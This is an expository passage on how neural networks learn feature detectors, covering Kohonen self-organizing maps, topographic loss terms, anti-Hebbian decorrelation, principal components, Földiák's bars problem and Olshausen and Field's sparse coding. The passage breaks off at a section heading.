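Both α and σ shrink during training. Kohonen recommends starting with a σ of about half the grid's diameter, so that each input moves much of the grid and a rough order forms everywhere at once. He then reduces σ over about a thousand steps, which lets nearby units become different. σ should not reach zero, because the process could then no longer order the units. In the 1982 version, only the learning rate shrank, and the neighborhood was always the winner and the eight units around it. When Kohonen let the next 16 units learn too, at a quarter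 of the rate, the map became ordered faster and more reliably, but he thought the final result was perhaps slightly worse.

One of Kohonen's 1982 experiments used ten units in a row and pure tones of different frequencies. Each unit received the outputs of five filters picked at random from a set of 20, so the units could have different inputs. After 2,000 steps, the units' preferred frequencies rose steadily along the row from 0.55 to 0.98, except that the tenth unit preferred 0.83. In another run, they fell from 0.99 to 0.59.

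Self-organizing maps depend on a balance between competition and cooperation among units. Kohonen found that if the interaction between units reached too far, all the weights tended toward the same value, which he called "collapse". If the interaction was too weak, a few units could end up representing large parts of the data, and the map usually had no order.

Kohonen derived the neighborhood from lateral connections in the cortex that resemble those in von der Malsburg's sheet. In his simulations these connections produced a compact cluster of active units, and he then replaced them with a simpler calculation. By 2013 he judged that attempts to build the neighborhood from purely neural parts had failed, and thought a chemical spreading from active cells was a more likely mechanism. The neighborhood, which creates the map's order, may therefore not come from lateral inhibition.

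### What a place on the grid adds

Cottrell, Fort and Pagès (2007), in *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm*, treat plain competitive learning as a map with no neighbors. Competitive learning reduces the average squared distance between each input and the nearest unit's weights, and renumbering the units doesn't change this average. Five units can therefore hold the same five sets of weights in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 equally good arrangements. When the units form a line with a neighborhood, only two of these arrangements are in order, one rising and one falling. For a square grid, Kohonen counted eight equally likely orientations of the same map.

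A privileged basis makes the unit axes special but does not determine which unit represents which feature. Kohonen's rule also constrains that assignment, so a unit's position gives information about what it prefers. The drawback is that neighboring units are largely redundant. In the first tone experiment, units 6 and 7 preferred 0.82 and 0.83, and a tone near either value would excite both. A feature therefore activates a patch of units, one of which responds most strongly.

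The number of units in the patch depends on how often its inputs occur. Kohonen varied how often inputs came from one half of their range and found that the share of the grid devoted to that half grew roughly in proportion. Common features can therefore leave fewer units for rare ones, as with Rumelhart and Zipser's adjustable thresholds.

### Maps of orientation and ocular dominance

The cortex is a test of this account because V1 maps several properties at once. Neighboring cells respond to neighboring places in the visual field. Preferred orientation also changes gradually across the surface, as does ocular dominance, the degree to which one eye drives a cell more strongly than the other.

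A model's rough resemblance to cortical orientation maps is weak evidence for the model. Baxter and Dow, in *Centric Models of the Orientation Map in Primary Visual Cortex*, point out that neighboring cells prefer similar angles, yet every small region contains many different angles. Any arrangement with both properties will look plausible when a physiologist samples it along a line with an electrode.

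Obermayer, Schulten and Blasdel, in *A comparison between a neural network model for the formation of brain maps*, made a more demanding comparison, using optical images of V1 in four macaques. They trained a Kohonen map of 512 by 512 units on inputs of five numbers: two for position in the visual field, two for the preferred orientation and how sharp the preference was, and one for the balance between the eyes.

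The trained map had the main features of the monkeys' cortex. In some regions, bands of similar orientation ran in parallel. Elsewhere there were "singularities", points around which the preferred angle turned through 180 degrees. Singularities tended to lie in the middle of the ocular dominance bands, and lines of equal orientation crossed the bands' borders at nearly right angles. The spacing of the pattern, measured by its frequency spectrum and by how similarity fell with distance, also matched the monkey data once both were on the same scale.

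Obermayer and colleagues explain the right angles geometrically. On a sheet that must cover five dimensions while keeping neighbors similar, two properties can rarely both change quickly in the same direction. So where ocular dominance changes quickly in one direction, orientation changes quickly in the perpendicular direction.

The simulation is good evidence about how the cortex arranges its cells, but it cannot explain how the cells become selective. Orientation and ocular dominance were coordinates of the input, so every unit had a preferred orientation by construction. The result also does not favor Kohonen's rule over other algorithms that fold a sheet through the same space, which Obermayer and colleagues say predict similar patterns.

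### What mathematicians have proved

The ordering is well understood when the units form a line and each input is a single number. Once the weights are in order, no input can put them out of order. Each step moves a unit's weight a fraction h of the way to the input, and h is larger for units closer to the winner. Weights that were nearer the input therefore stay nearer, and none can pass another.

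Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, extended an earlier proof to show that a line of units with a fixed learning rate will become ordered in finite time with probability one, whatever its initial state. Their proof covers any neighborhood function that falls with distance, but in practice both the learning rate and the neighborhood shrink. Cottrell and colleagues report that all the results assume a fixed neighborhood, and that nobody had proved that ordering is certain when the learning rate falls to zero.

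In two dimensions, order is hard even to define. Suppose four units form a square on the grid and their weights form a square in the input space. Erwin and colleagues observe that a long run of inputs near the center, always slightly closer to one corner, will pull two opposite corners together until they are closer to each other than to the remaining corner. Cottrell and colleagues describe a proof that a square grid with eight neighbors per unit can leave its ordered state, even at a very low learning rate. Simulations still produce stable maps, and researchers agree that the algorithm usually works.

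A further gap is more relevant to what the units detect. Erwin and colleagues proved that, for continuous data, the standard rule does not descend any single cost function. Each unit can have its own cost function, but these functions need not be compatible. We therefore cannot say what the finished map as a whole minimizes, although we can for plain competitive learning. A cost function does exist for a finite data set. It sums each input's squared distance to the winner and, with smaller weights, to the winner's neighbors. *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) also describes variants that choose the winner by its neighbors' distances as well as its own. These variants have a cost function, and the standard rule closely approximates them.

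### Prototypes on a folded sheet

Each unit in a Kohonen map holds a prototype, a pattern of the same kind as a whole input. When learning settles, a unit's weights are the average of all inputs, each weighted by how close the unit is on the grid to that input's winner. For example, a map might have three units in a line and inputs that are always either 0 or 1, with each unit learning only from its own wins and those of its immediate neighbors. Unit 1 settles at 0 and unit 3 at 1. Unit 2 never wins, but it learns equally from both neighbors and settles at 0.5. It has learned, unlike a dead unit stuck at its starting weights, but its preferred input never occurs. The neighborhood can thus create apparent detectors for things that are not in the data.

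Prototypes also combine properties. In Obermayer and colleagues' map, the best unit for a given input specifies a place, an orientation and an eye. Many units share the orientation "45 degrees", so no single unit stands for it. Five properties with ten distinguishable values each would give 100,000 combinations.

Kohonen did not expect the map to find features in raw images. He warned in 2013 that a small shift or a change of lighting makes two pictures of the same object too different to compare pixel by pixel, and he recommended extracting suitable features first and letting the map arrange those. He also found that a weighted sum of a few well-matching prototypes, with no negative weights, describes an input more accurately than the winner alone. This method no longer assigns each input to a single category, but it applies only after a map has learned its prototypes in the usual way.

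When the data have more dimensions than the grid, the map must fold or leave something out. For example, a line of 25 units might cover a square of inputs in five rows, running left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on. Adjacent units always have similar preferences, but units with similar preferences can be far apart on the line. Unit 1, at the start of the first row, lies directly beside unit 10, at the end of the second, so two nearly identical inputs can activate units nine places apart. In the monkeys' V1, the same orientation recurs about every 0.7 millimeters, so a feature has many patches.

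The map can stay flat if the data vary only a little in the extra dimensions. Cottrell and colleagues give a theorem that an equilibrium that ignores such a dimension is stable if the variation along it is small enough. A real but weak feature may then have no unit or patch that represents it.

### Networks trained with a spatial cost

Several recent networks place the units of a modern architecture on a grid and add a loss term that makes neighboring units similar. They have no winner-take-all rule, so they show the neighborhood's effect largely without competition.

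In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict the next word, with each layer's 784 units arranged on a 28 by 28 grid. They added a loss term, ½(1 − r), where r measures how well the correlation between two units' activities tracks their closeness on the grid. They then measured how the differences between units' responses to verbs and nouns clustered on the grid, using Moran's I, which is 1 when neighbors match perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.48 with the loss term and 0.11 without it. Blurring the activities to imitate a brain scan raised these values to 0.81 and 0.60, which shows that averaging over neighbors can make a layer look considerably more orderly than its units are.

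Clustering shows where selective units are, but not how selective each one is. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of images, sound and text with a similar spatial loss. Units that preferred faces formed a patch whose responses to ten kinds of stimuli correlated at 0.88 with those of a face-selective area in the human brain, but their preference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The same model trained without the spatial loss matched the human response profiles about as well, although its selective units were scattered across the sheet, so the loss had mainly changed where the selective units were.

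In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained an image classifier with and without a penalty on differences between neighboring units' weights. They scored each unit from 0 (equal activity across 100 image classes) to 1 (activity on one class only). The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

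The penalty did change groups of units. For each class, they took the 16 most active units, recorded their activities on an image of that class, and copied these in while the network processed another image. Without the penalty, this changed the score for the class 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units did. With the strongest penalty, it changed the score 2.79 times as much. The groups hardly formed patches, though, as their members were only 6 per cent closer together than in the ordinary network. Scoring units by image class could also miss units that had become selective for a texture or a part of an object.

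*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) trains image and language models with a loss that rewards a grid of weights for resembling a blurred copy of itself. In both kinds of model, smoother grids had lower effective dimensionality, a measure that equals the number of units if all vary independently and by the same amount, and 1 if all rise and fall together. Making neighbors alike leaves a layer with fewer independent signals than units, which works against giving each unit its own feature.

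## Decorrelation by anti-Hebbian connections

Kohonen's neighborhood makes nearby units learn similar patterns. Connections within a layer can instead learn to make two units inhibit each other if they are often active together. This pushes the units toward different features, whereas Rumelhart and Zipser relied on random starting weights to make units differ. It also still allows several units to be active at once.

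### Barlow's redundancy reduction

The theory behind these connections comes from Barlow, who proposed in the early 1960s that the senses should recode their input to reduce its redundancy, meaning the statistical dependence between its elements. Olshausen explains in *Linear Hebbian learning and PCA* that objects in the world are largely independent of one another, but each reflects light onto many receptors in the eye, so the receptors' activities depend on one another in complicated ways. A code with independent elements might recover the separate objects.

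Redundancy, measured in bits, is the sum of the information that units carry separately minus the information they carry together. An on/off unit that is active half the time carries 1 bit. Two such units together carry 2 bits if they are independent, but only 1 bit if their activities always match, so the redundancy in the matching case is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Barlow argued in *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) that redundancy is also a source of knowledge. Regularities in past input make up a model of "what usually happens", and an animal that compares new input with this model can notice anything unusual at once. Independent elements make the comparison easy, because the expected frequency of any combination is the product of the frequencies of its parts. If two features each appear in 10 per cent of images, they should appear together in 1 per cent. If they appear together in 5 per cent, the pairing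 is what Barlow called a "suspicious coincidence".

However, Foldiak and Endres call independence necessary but not sufficient for a code in which separate elements represent separate aspects of an item.

### Two units that learn to inhibit each other

Full independence involves every combination of units, so most early networks aimed for something weaker. Two activities that each average zero are uncorrelated if their product also averages zero. An anti-Hebbian rule pushes that average toward zero by changing the connection between units i and j by

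Δwᵢⱼ = −α yᵢ yⱼ

where yᵢ and yⱼ are the two activities and α is the learning rate. When both activities have the same sign, the connection becomes more inhibitory. When they have opposite signs, it becomes less so.

Barlow and Foldiak (1989), in *Adaptation and decorrelation in the cortex*, applied this rule to a layer of linear units, each with its own input and with connections from the other units. Two units are enough to show where it converges. Suppose inputs x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. With the same lateral weight w in both directions, the activities settle at

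y₁ = x₁ + w y₂ = (x₁ + w x₂) / (1 − w²)
y₂ = x₂ + w y₁ = (x₂ + w x₁) / (1 − w²)

and the average of y₁y₂ is

(0.8 (1 + w²) + 2w) / (1 − w²)²

With no connection, this average is 0.8, so the rule makes w negative. Learning stops at w = −0.5, where the numerator is 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0. The first unit's activity is then 1.33x₁ − 0.67x₂, a scaled copy of its own input minus a share of its neighbor's. The two activities are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 0.8.

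The final weight depends only on the variances and correlation of the inputs, so two data sets that share these values give the same network, whatever caused the correlation. Such data sets can still differ greatly. Harpur (1997), in a Cambridge dissertation on networks of this kind, plots four clouds of points with very different shapes but identical variances and correlations.

### The rotation that whitening leaves free

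Activities that are uncorrelated and have equal variance are white. For a white layer with variances of 1, the covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. A rotation R turns it into R I Rᵀ = R Rᵀ = I, so the rotated activities are white too. A rule that only whitens the activities therefore cannot single out one set of unit axes.

Whitening leaves much of the weight matrix undetermined. A linear layer with n inputs and n units has n² weights. Whitening imposes n(n + 1)/2 conditions on them, one for each unit's variance and one for each pair of units, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 angles free. Two units have three conditions and one free angle, and 64 units that receive patches of 8 by 8 pixels have 2,080 conditions and 2,016 free angles.

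A case with known features shows what the free angle hides. Let s₁ and s₂ be two independent sources with a variance of 1, each following a Laplace distribution, which produces many values near zero and a few large ones. A layer with one unit per source would be a perfect pair of detectors. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

u = (s₁ + s₂) / √2
v = (s₂ − s₁) / √2

The average of uv is half the variance of s₂ minus half the variance of s₁, which is zero. The rotated units are as uncorrelated as the originals, but each responds equally to both sources.

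To tell the two layers apart, we need a statistic that goes beyond products of pairs. One is excess kurtosis, which for an activity y with zero mean is

(average of y⁴) / (average of y²)² − 3

It is zero for a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, and positive for distributions with a sharper peak and heavier tails. A Laplace source has an excess kurtosis of 3. Mixing independent sources makes their distribution more like a Gaussian, and at a rotation angle θ the excess kurtosis of each unit is

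3 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

At 45 degrees the kurtosis is 3 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1.5. It returns to 3 only when each unit again carries one source, so maximizing kurtosis would find the detectors.

The rotated activities are also dependent, despite being uncorrelated. If they were independent, the average of u²v² would be 1, but it is 2.5 because a large value of either source makes both u and v large. Harpur warns that people often confuse "uncorrelated" with "independent", and quotes a textbook that does so.

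If the sources had been Gaussian, the rotated activities would also have been independent, and no method could have recovered the original axes from the data. Single-unit detectors for these sources therefore depend on the shape of the data's distribution as well as on the learning rule. Researchers have studied kurtosis as a measure only for units that can have negative activity, and Foldiak and Endres doubt that it makes sense for firing rates, which cannot be negative.

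Whitening is still a useful first step. If the inputs are a linear mixture of independent sources, whitening makes the source directions perpendicular, so only a rotation remains to be found. But Harpur shows that two extreme data points can stop them from being perpendicular. Whitening also fails to do this if there are more sources than inputs, because three directions in a plane, for example, cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

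### Principal components

Additional constraints can remove the free rotation, as in principal component analysis, which chooses perpendicular directions in order of variance. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The resulting activities are uncorrelated, and the directions are unique if no two of the variances are equal.

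A single unit with a Hebbian rule learns the first component. If the two inputs again have a correlation of 0.8, and each weight grows in proportion to the average product of its input and the unit's activity, then w₁ grows at the rate w₁ + 0.8w₂, and w₂ at the rate w₂ + 0.8w₁. The part of the weight vector along (1, 1) therefore grows exponentially at a rate of 1.8, and the part along (1, −1) at a rate of 0.2. If the two parts start out equal, the first is about five times as large as the second after one unit of time and nearly 25 times as large after two.

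The weights would also grow forever. Erkki Oja solved this in 1982 with the rule

Δw = α y (x − y w)

Here y w is the input pattern that the unit's activity would predict, so the unit learns only from the difference between the actual input and this prediction. In the example, its weights settle at (0.71, 0.71), a vector of length 1.

Several units that followed this rule separately would all learn the same component. To prevent this, each unit can subtract what other units have explained too. In Oja's subspace rule, it subtracts the contributions of all the units:

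Δwᵢ = α yᵢ (x − Σⱼ yⱼ wⱼ), summed over every unit j

In the version from Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, the units have a fixed order, and unit i subtracts only its own contribution and those of earlier units:

Δwᵢ = α yᵢ (x − Σⱼ yⱼ wⱼ), summed over j ≤ i

This small change determines whether the axes are fixed. Under the subspace rule, the layer's prediction is WᵀWx, where W is the matrix of weights. Replacing W with RW, where R is any orthogonal matrix, gives WᵀRᵀRWx, which equals WᵀWx because RᵀR = I. So the units learn which subspace contains the most variance but can settle on any perpendicular axes within it. Harpur points out that the subspace rule is identical to training a linear autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input through a small hidden layer) with the same weights in both directions.

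Sanger proved that the ordered rule converges to the principal components themselves, in order, from almost any starting weights. He wrote that the hidden units of an ordinary linear autoencoder, by contrast, tend to have roughly equal variances and remain correlated, and that what each one learns may depend on the starting weights and the order of the examples. He also showed that the ordering is useful for compressing images. He trained eight units on blocks of 64 pixels from a photograph and stored the first two activities with 5 bits each, the third with 3 and the other five with 2 each. This reduced each block from 512 bits to 23 and still gave a recognizable picture.

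Sanger thought it reasonable to believe that units with high variance respond to features of the input. Harpur objects that principal components can match the true features only if those features are perpendicular, and that rescaling one input changes the components. In his example, two heavy-tailed sources lie at 18 and 60 degrees to the horizontal. Both are plainly visible in a plot of the data, but the principal components point in quite different directions. On white data, every direction has the same variance, so nothing in the data determines which axes Sanger's rule finds. The units have distinct roles because the designer put them in an order. This ordering gives the network a privileged basis but does not ensure that features align with it.

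### Földiák's nonlinear network

In 1989 Földiák built a network of linear units that combined Oja's rule for the input connections with anti-Hebbian connections between the units. These lateral connections kept the units from all learning the first principal component, without Sanger's fixed order. A year later Földiák published a network of on/off units with adjustable thresholds, which could learn features that the linear rules could not.

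A Japanese lecture handout on this work, *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2009), sets out its equations. The inputs xⱼ are 0 or 1. For each input pattern, the units' provisional activities yᵢ\* change according to

dyᵢ\*/dt = f(Σⱼ qᵢⱼ xⱼ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ\* − tᵢ) − yᵢ\*

until they settle. The qᵢⱼ are weights from the input, the wᵢⱼ are inhibitory weights between units, and tᵢ is the unit's threshold. The function f is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−λu)), which turns any number u into a value between 0 and 1, more abruptly for larger λ. The network then rounds each activity to 0 or 1, giving yᵢ, and applies three learning rules:

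| What changes | Rule |
|---|---|
| Weights from the input (Hebbian) | Δqᵢⱼ = β yᵢ (xⱼ − qᵢⱼ) |
| Weights between units (anti-Hebbian) | Δwᵢⱼ = −α (yᵢ yⱼ − p²) |
| Thresholds | Δtᵢ = γ (yᵢ − p) |

The designer chooses p, the share of inputs for which each unit should be active. If p is 1/8 and γ is 0.02, a unit's threshold rises by 0.0175 each time it is active and falls by 0.0025 each time it is silent. These changes cancel out when the unit is silent seven times for every time it is active.

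If two units are independent and each is active for 1/8 of the inputs, both are active together for p² = 1/64 of the inputs. With α = 0.1, the connection between them becomes more inhibitory by about 0.098 whenever both are active and less inhibitory by about 0.0016 otherwise, so it settles when they are active together for 1/64 of the inputs. The weights can inhibit but never excite. Two on/off units are independent if and only if they are uncorrelated, but groups of three or more can still be dependent when every pair is uncorrelated.

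The Hebbian rule moves only the weights of active units toward the current input, as in competitive learning. Each weight therefore settles at the probability that its input is on when the unit is active.

The anti-Hebbian rule still uses only products of pairs of activities. But each activity is now a nonlinear function of the input, so the products depend on more than the variances and correlations of the inputs. Földiák stressed that the network is not limited to pairwise correlations. The higher-order statistics that a nonlinear unit picks up depend on the exact form of the nonlinearity, as Olshausen notes, so nonlinearity alone does not determine what the unit will detect.

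### The bars problem

Földiák tested the network on a harder version of Rumelhart and Zipser's lines. Each image was a grid of 8 by 8 pixels that could contain any of eight horizontal and eight vertical bars. Each bar appeared with a probability of 1/8, independently of the others, so an image contained two bars on average. A pixel was on if at least one bar covered it. The network had 16 units, and after 1,200 images each unit responded to a different bar.

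A single winner-take-all group would need a separate unit for each of the 65,026 distinct images that Harpur counts. Földiák's network represents them with 16 units, because the units for all the bars in an image can be active together.

The learning rules also show why inhibition is necessary here. When a unit detects one horizontal bar, its weights on the eight pixels of that bar settle at 1. Every other pixel lies on one vertical bar and one other horizontal bar, so it is on with probability 1 − (7/8)² = 0.23 when the unit is active, and its weight settles at that value. The unit's own bar gives it a drive of 8. A vertical bar crosses that bar at one pixel, so it gives the unit a drive of 1 + 7 × 0.23 = 2.6. Four vertical bars give the unit 10.6, so no threshold could make it respond to its own bar and ignore those four.

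Now suppose the threshold is 5 and each of the other active units inhibits this one by 2. The unit's own bar still gives a drive of 8, which activates it. Four vertical bars alone give 10.6 − 8 = 2.6, so it stays inactive. Its own bar together with the four vertical bars gives 14.6 − 8 = 6.6, which activates it. The anti-Hebbian rule can learn this kind of inhibition because a unit that responded to groups of vertical bars would be active together with the vertical units more often than 1/64 of the time.

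Földiák uses Hebbian connections to find suspicious coincidences in the input, adjustable thresholds to keep activity rare, and anti-Hebbian connections to reduce redundancy. Competition is necessary in this network but not sufficient. Without the anti-Hebbian connections, several units could learn the same bar and leave other bars undetected. Without adjustable thresholds, some units might stay dead, as in competitive learning. And if the input weights stayed random, the other two rules could still make the units rarely active and nearly uncorrelated, but the units would have no particular relation to the bars.

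The experiment is favorable to the network in other ways. The bars are independent, as the learning rules assume. There are as many units as bars, a convenience the handout also notes, and p matches the frequency of the bars. The result is strong evidence that such a network can find true features when its settings fit the data, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when the number of features is unknown.

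### Letters

Földiák's second experiment used 82 characters from a computer font, which do not have such a neat set of causes. Each character was drawn on 120 pixels and presented in proportion to its frequency in an English text. The network again had 16 units and received 16,000 presentations.

Each character activated between zero and four units, and the characters shared 48 different codes, three times as many as a winner-take-all group of 16 units could have produced. Some characters became indistinguishable. For example, the letters k, B, R and F all activated the same two units. The code still lost little information on average (it carried 4.22 bits, compared with 4.34 for the characters), because rare characters have little weight in the average.

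Redundancy fell sharply from the pixels to the units. The entropies of the individual pixels summed to 24.14 bits, so the redundancy was 4.6 times the information in the characters. The entropies of the individual units summed to 5.86 bits, so the redundancy was 0.39 times the information in the code. Common characters also tended to activate fewer units than rare ones, which keeps both total activity and the average description length low.

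This is a success by Barlow's criterion, but it does not show that each unit detects a feature. Most units had to take part in the codes for several characters, and letters have no agreed list of parts to check the units against. We cannot tell from the entropies whether a unit detects a stroke that its characters share or responds to a group of characters that merely helps to make the code compact.

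### When networks fail the test

The bars problem became a standard benchmark. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009) solved it with another combination of local learning, regulation of each unit's activity and adaptive lateral inhibition. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a series of later networks, some with spiking units, back to Földiák's network. Harpur's experiments are especially useful because he varied the number of units, the density of the bars and the constraints on activity.

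In his network, which has no lateral connections, each active unit subtracts its own pattern from the input, and the other units respond to what remains. Two units compete only to the extent that their patterns overlap. Activities cannot be negative, and weights must lie between 0 and 1. When each of 16 bars appeared with probability 0.3, or nearly five bars per image, a network of 16 units typically found all the bars after about 2,000 images.

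Harpur then varied the number of units from 8 to 64. When there were too few, each unit typically represented one bar, but its weights also contained traces of the bars that had no unit. When there were too many, 16 units found the bars. Some of the rest learned noisy copies or stayed close to their random starting weights, while others looked like detectors for combinations of bars, even though these combinations were not separate causes of the images. The number of units thus had a much smaller effect than in Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments, where it determined which letters the units detected.

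The density of the bars mattered because the network adds patterns. Where two bars crossed, it predicted a value of 2, but the pixel's value was 1. This caused few problems when crossings were rare, but the basic network was reliable only when each bar's probability of appearing was no higher than about 0.4.

Overlap caused a clearer failure when Harpur used squares, crosses and diagonal lines in 16 positions each, which made 48 features, more than the 36 pixels in the input grid. When pixel values were summed where shapes overlapped, a network of 64 units found all 48 features and left 16 units unused. When overlapping pixels instead had the same value as other active pixels, the network still found most of the squares and some of the crosses, but most of the units for diagonal lines learned only two of the line's three pixels.

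In another experiment, Harpur created four features by choosing 16 random numbers for each, and mixed them in random positive amounts. With activities limited to zero or more, four units learned close approximations to the four features. The match was inexact because patterns slightly further apart than the true ones can also reconstruct all the data without negative activities. When he allowed negative activities, the network quickly settled on patterns with no recognizable relation to the features, since any four patterns that span the same space can reconstruct the data perfectly. The units competed through the same subtraction in both cases, so the ban on negative activity, not the competition, tied single units to single features.

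## Sparse coding and independent component analysis of natural images

Harpur's four units found the right features only when he prevented their activities from going negative. A penalty on activity can also match individual units to features, even if activities may have either sign. Olshausen and Field added such a penalty to a network that reconstructs photographs in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). Most of the network's units came to resemble the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in V1.

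### Images as sums of basis functions

Sparse coding describes an image as a sum of learned patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at (x, y). The pattern φᵢ is the basis function of unit i, and aᵢ is the unit's activity, usually called its coefficient. The coefficients change with every image, while the basis functions change only slowly, through learning.

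Olshausen and Field looked for basis functions that could describe any natural image with few coefficients far from zero. They expressed this aim as a cost to minimize:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ / σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over all pixels, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The constant λ sets the importance of sparsity relative to accuracy, and σ sets the scale of activity in the penalty. Setting S(x) to |x|, log(1 + x²) or −e^(−x²) gave similar results.

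A second paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), gives E a probabilistic interpretation. The coefficients that minimize E are the most probable ones if the reconstruction errors are Gaussian and each coefficient independently follows a distribution that the penalty defines. The penalty |x| gives a Laplace distribution, and log(1 + x²) gives a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails. Using such a penalty therefore means assuming that the causes of images are independent and that most are absent from any given image.

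The network minimizes E in two loops. For each image, an inner loop adjusts the coefficients while the basis functions stay fixed. An outer loop then changes the basis functions slightly, using the average over many images.

### Lateral inhibition in the inner loop

In the inner loop, each coefficient moves in the direction that reduces E. Apart from constant factors, its rate of change is

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

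The drive bᵢ is the sum over all pixels of φᵢ times the image, as in an ordinary unit with weights φᵢ. Cᵢⱼ is the sum over all pixels of φᵢ times φⱼ, which measures how much the two basis functions overlap. S′ is the slope of the penalty, and the term containing it pulls each activity toward zero.

The middle term is lateral inhibition. An active unit j reduces the activity of unit i in proportion to its own activity and to their overlap. Units whose basis functions don't overlap have no effect on each other. (The sum also includes unit i itself, which keeps its activity from growing without limit.)

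Suppose images have two pixels, and two units have the basis functions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their overlap is 0.8. The image (1, 0) matches the first basis function exactly, but it drives the units at 1.0 and 0.8, so without inhibition both would respond strongly. If we leave out the penalty, the activities settle where

a₁ = 1.0 − 0.8 a₂
a₂ = 0.8 − 0.8 a₁

which gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. These are the equations for two mutually inhibiting units in the horseshoe crab's eye, with k = 0.8. The inhibition removes exactly the part of the second unit's drive that comes from its resemblance to the first. Unlike winner-take-all competition, it still lets both units respond when both patterns are present. The image (1.8, 0.6) is the sum of the two basis functions, and it produces an activity of 1 in each unit.

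Harpur independently developed the same dynamics. The subtraction in his network is mathematically equivalent to inhibition by overlap. To study the inner loop alone, he fixed the weights of six units to the patterns a, ab, abc, cd, de and def, where each letter stands for one input line. He did not allow negative activities. When lines a and b were active, only the ab unit responded, although the a and abc units matched part of the input. When a, c and d were active, the a and cd units both responded fully.

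Földiák's network needed a separate rule to learn the strength of each inhibitory connection. In sparse coding, the basis functions determine these strengths, so the inhibition is correct for the current basis functions throughout learning.

### How the penalty selects the unit axes

Inhibition by overlap makes the reconstruction accurate, but accuracy alone does not favor any particular axes. If the basis functions are perpendicular and equally long, rotating them and the coefficients together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, just as a rotation leaves white activities white. The penalty breaks this symmetry, as two coefficient vectors of equal length show:

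| Coefficients | x² | \|x\| (L1) | log(1 + x²) | −e^(−x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | −1.37 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.81 | −1.21 |

For an activity vector of fixed length, each of Olshausen and Field's three penalties is lower when only one unit is active than when several share the activity. They illustrated this with a plot of log(1 + x²) for two coefficients, in which the penalty is lowest along the axes. A penalty on squared activity would not distinguish the axes from other directions, because it depends only on the vector's length.

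The choice of penalty matters more when activities are weak. When x is small, log(1 + x²) is almost equal to x². If both vectors in the table were a tenth as long, their penalties would be 0.00995 and 0.00998, so the sparser vector would hardly be favored.

Harpur adds that a sparse code should use one large coefficient rather than two smaller ones that add up to it. This choice arises when two units have nearly the same basis function. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, since 1 = 0.5 + 0.5. Under log(1 + x²), splitting an activity of 1 into two of 0.5 lowers the total penalty from 0.69 to 0.45, but splitting an activity of 4 into two of 2 raises it from 2.83 to 3.22. A network with this penalty can therefore concentrate strong instances of a feature in one unit while spreading weak ones over several similar units.

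### Learning the basis functions

Once the coefficients have settled, the outer loop changes each basis function by

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩

where Î is the reconstructed image, η is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an average over images. This is Hebbian learning on the residual, the part of the image that the reconstruction misses. A unit that was active when the error occurred changes its basis function to reduce it.

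The penalty affects learning even though it does not appear in this rule, because it keeps the coefficients smaller than an exact reconstruction would require. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), appearing one at a time and equally often, and the network starts with perpendicular basis functions rotated by 20 degrees, (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94). For the image (1, 0), the drives are 0.94 and −0.34. Without a penalty, these are also the final coefficients. The reconstruction is then exact, so the residual is zero and the basis functions never rotate toward the true features.

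Now suppose an L1 penalty pulls each coefficient 0.2 closer to zero. The coefficients become 0.74 and −0.14, the reconstruction is (0.74, 0.12) and the residual is (0.26, −0.12). The first basis function changes in proportion to 0.74 times this residual, or (0.19, −0.09). The image (0, 1) changes it in proportion to (0.02, 0.04). Together the two images increase its first value and reduce its second, which turns it toward the true feature (1, 0). Olshausen and Field describe the algorithm as seeking basis functions whose coefficients can "tolerate 'sparsification'" with the least reconstruction error.

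Sparse coding also needs a constraint on the size of the basis functions. As Hoyer explains in *Non-negative sparse coding*, doubling a basis function and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, and repeating this removes the penalty's influence. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each basis function so that all coefficients kept the same variance, while Harpur fixed the lengths directly.

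### Three datasets with known components

Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on three artificial datasets. The first contained images made of individual pixels, each with an independent random strength that was usually small and occasionally large. The second used gratings (regular light and dark stripes covering the whole image) instead of pixels. The third used Gabor functions, which are short patches of grating that fade with distance from their center. The Gabor functions overlapped and were not perpendicular to one another, so principal component analysis could not have found them.

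The network recovered the components from random starting values in all three cases. The same learning rule produced local units for the pixels, which each occupy a single point, and global units for the gratings, which each fill the whole image, so it has no built-in bias toward edges or local patterns.

These results support the premise that units can detect features present in the data. As with Földiák's bars, however, the data matched the network's assumptions, because the components were sparse and independent and combined by addition.

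### Why principal components miss edges

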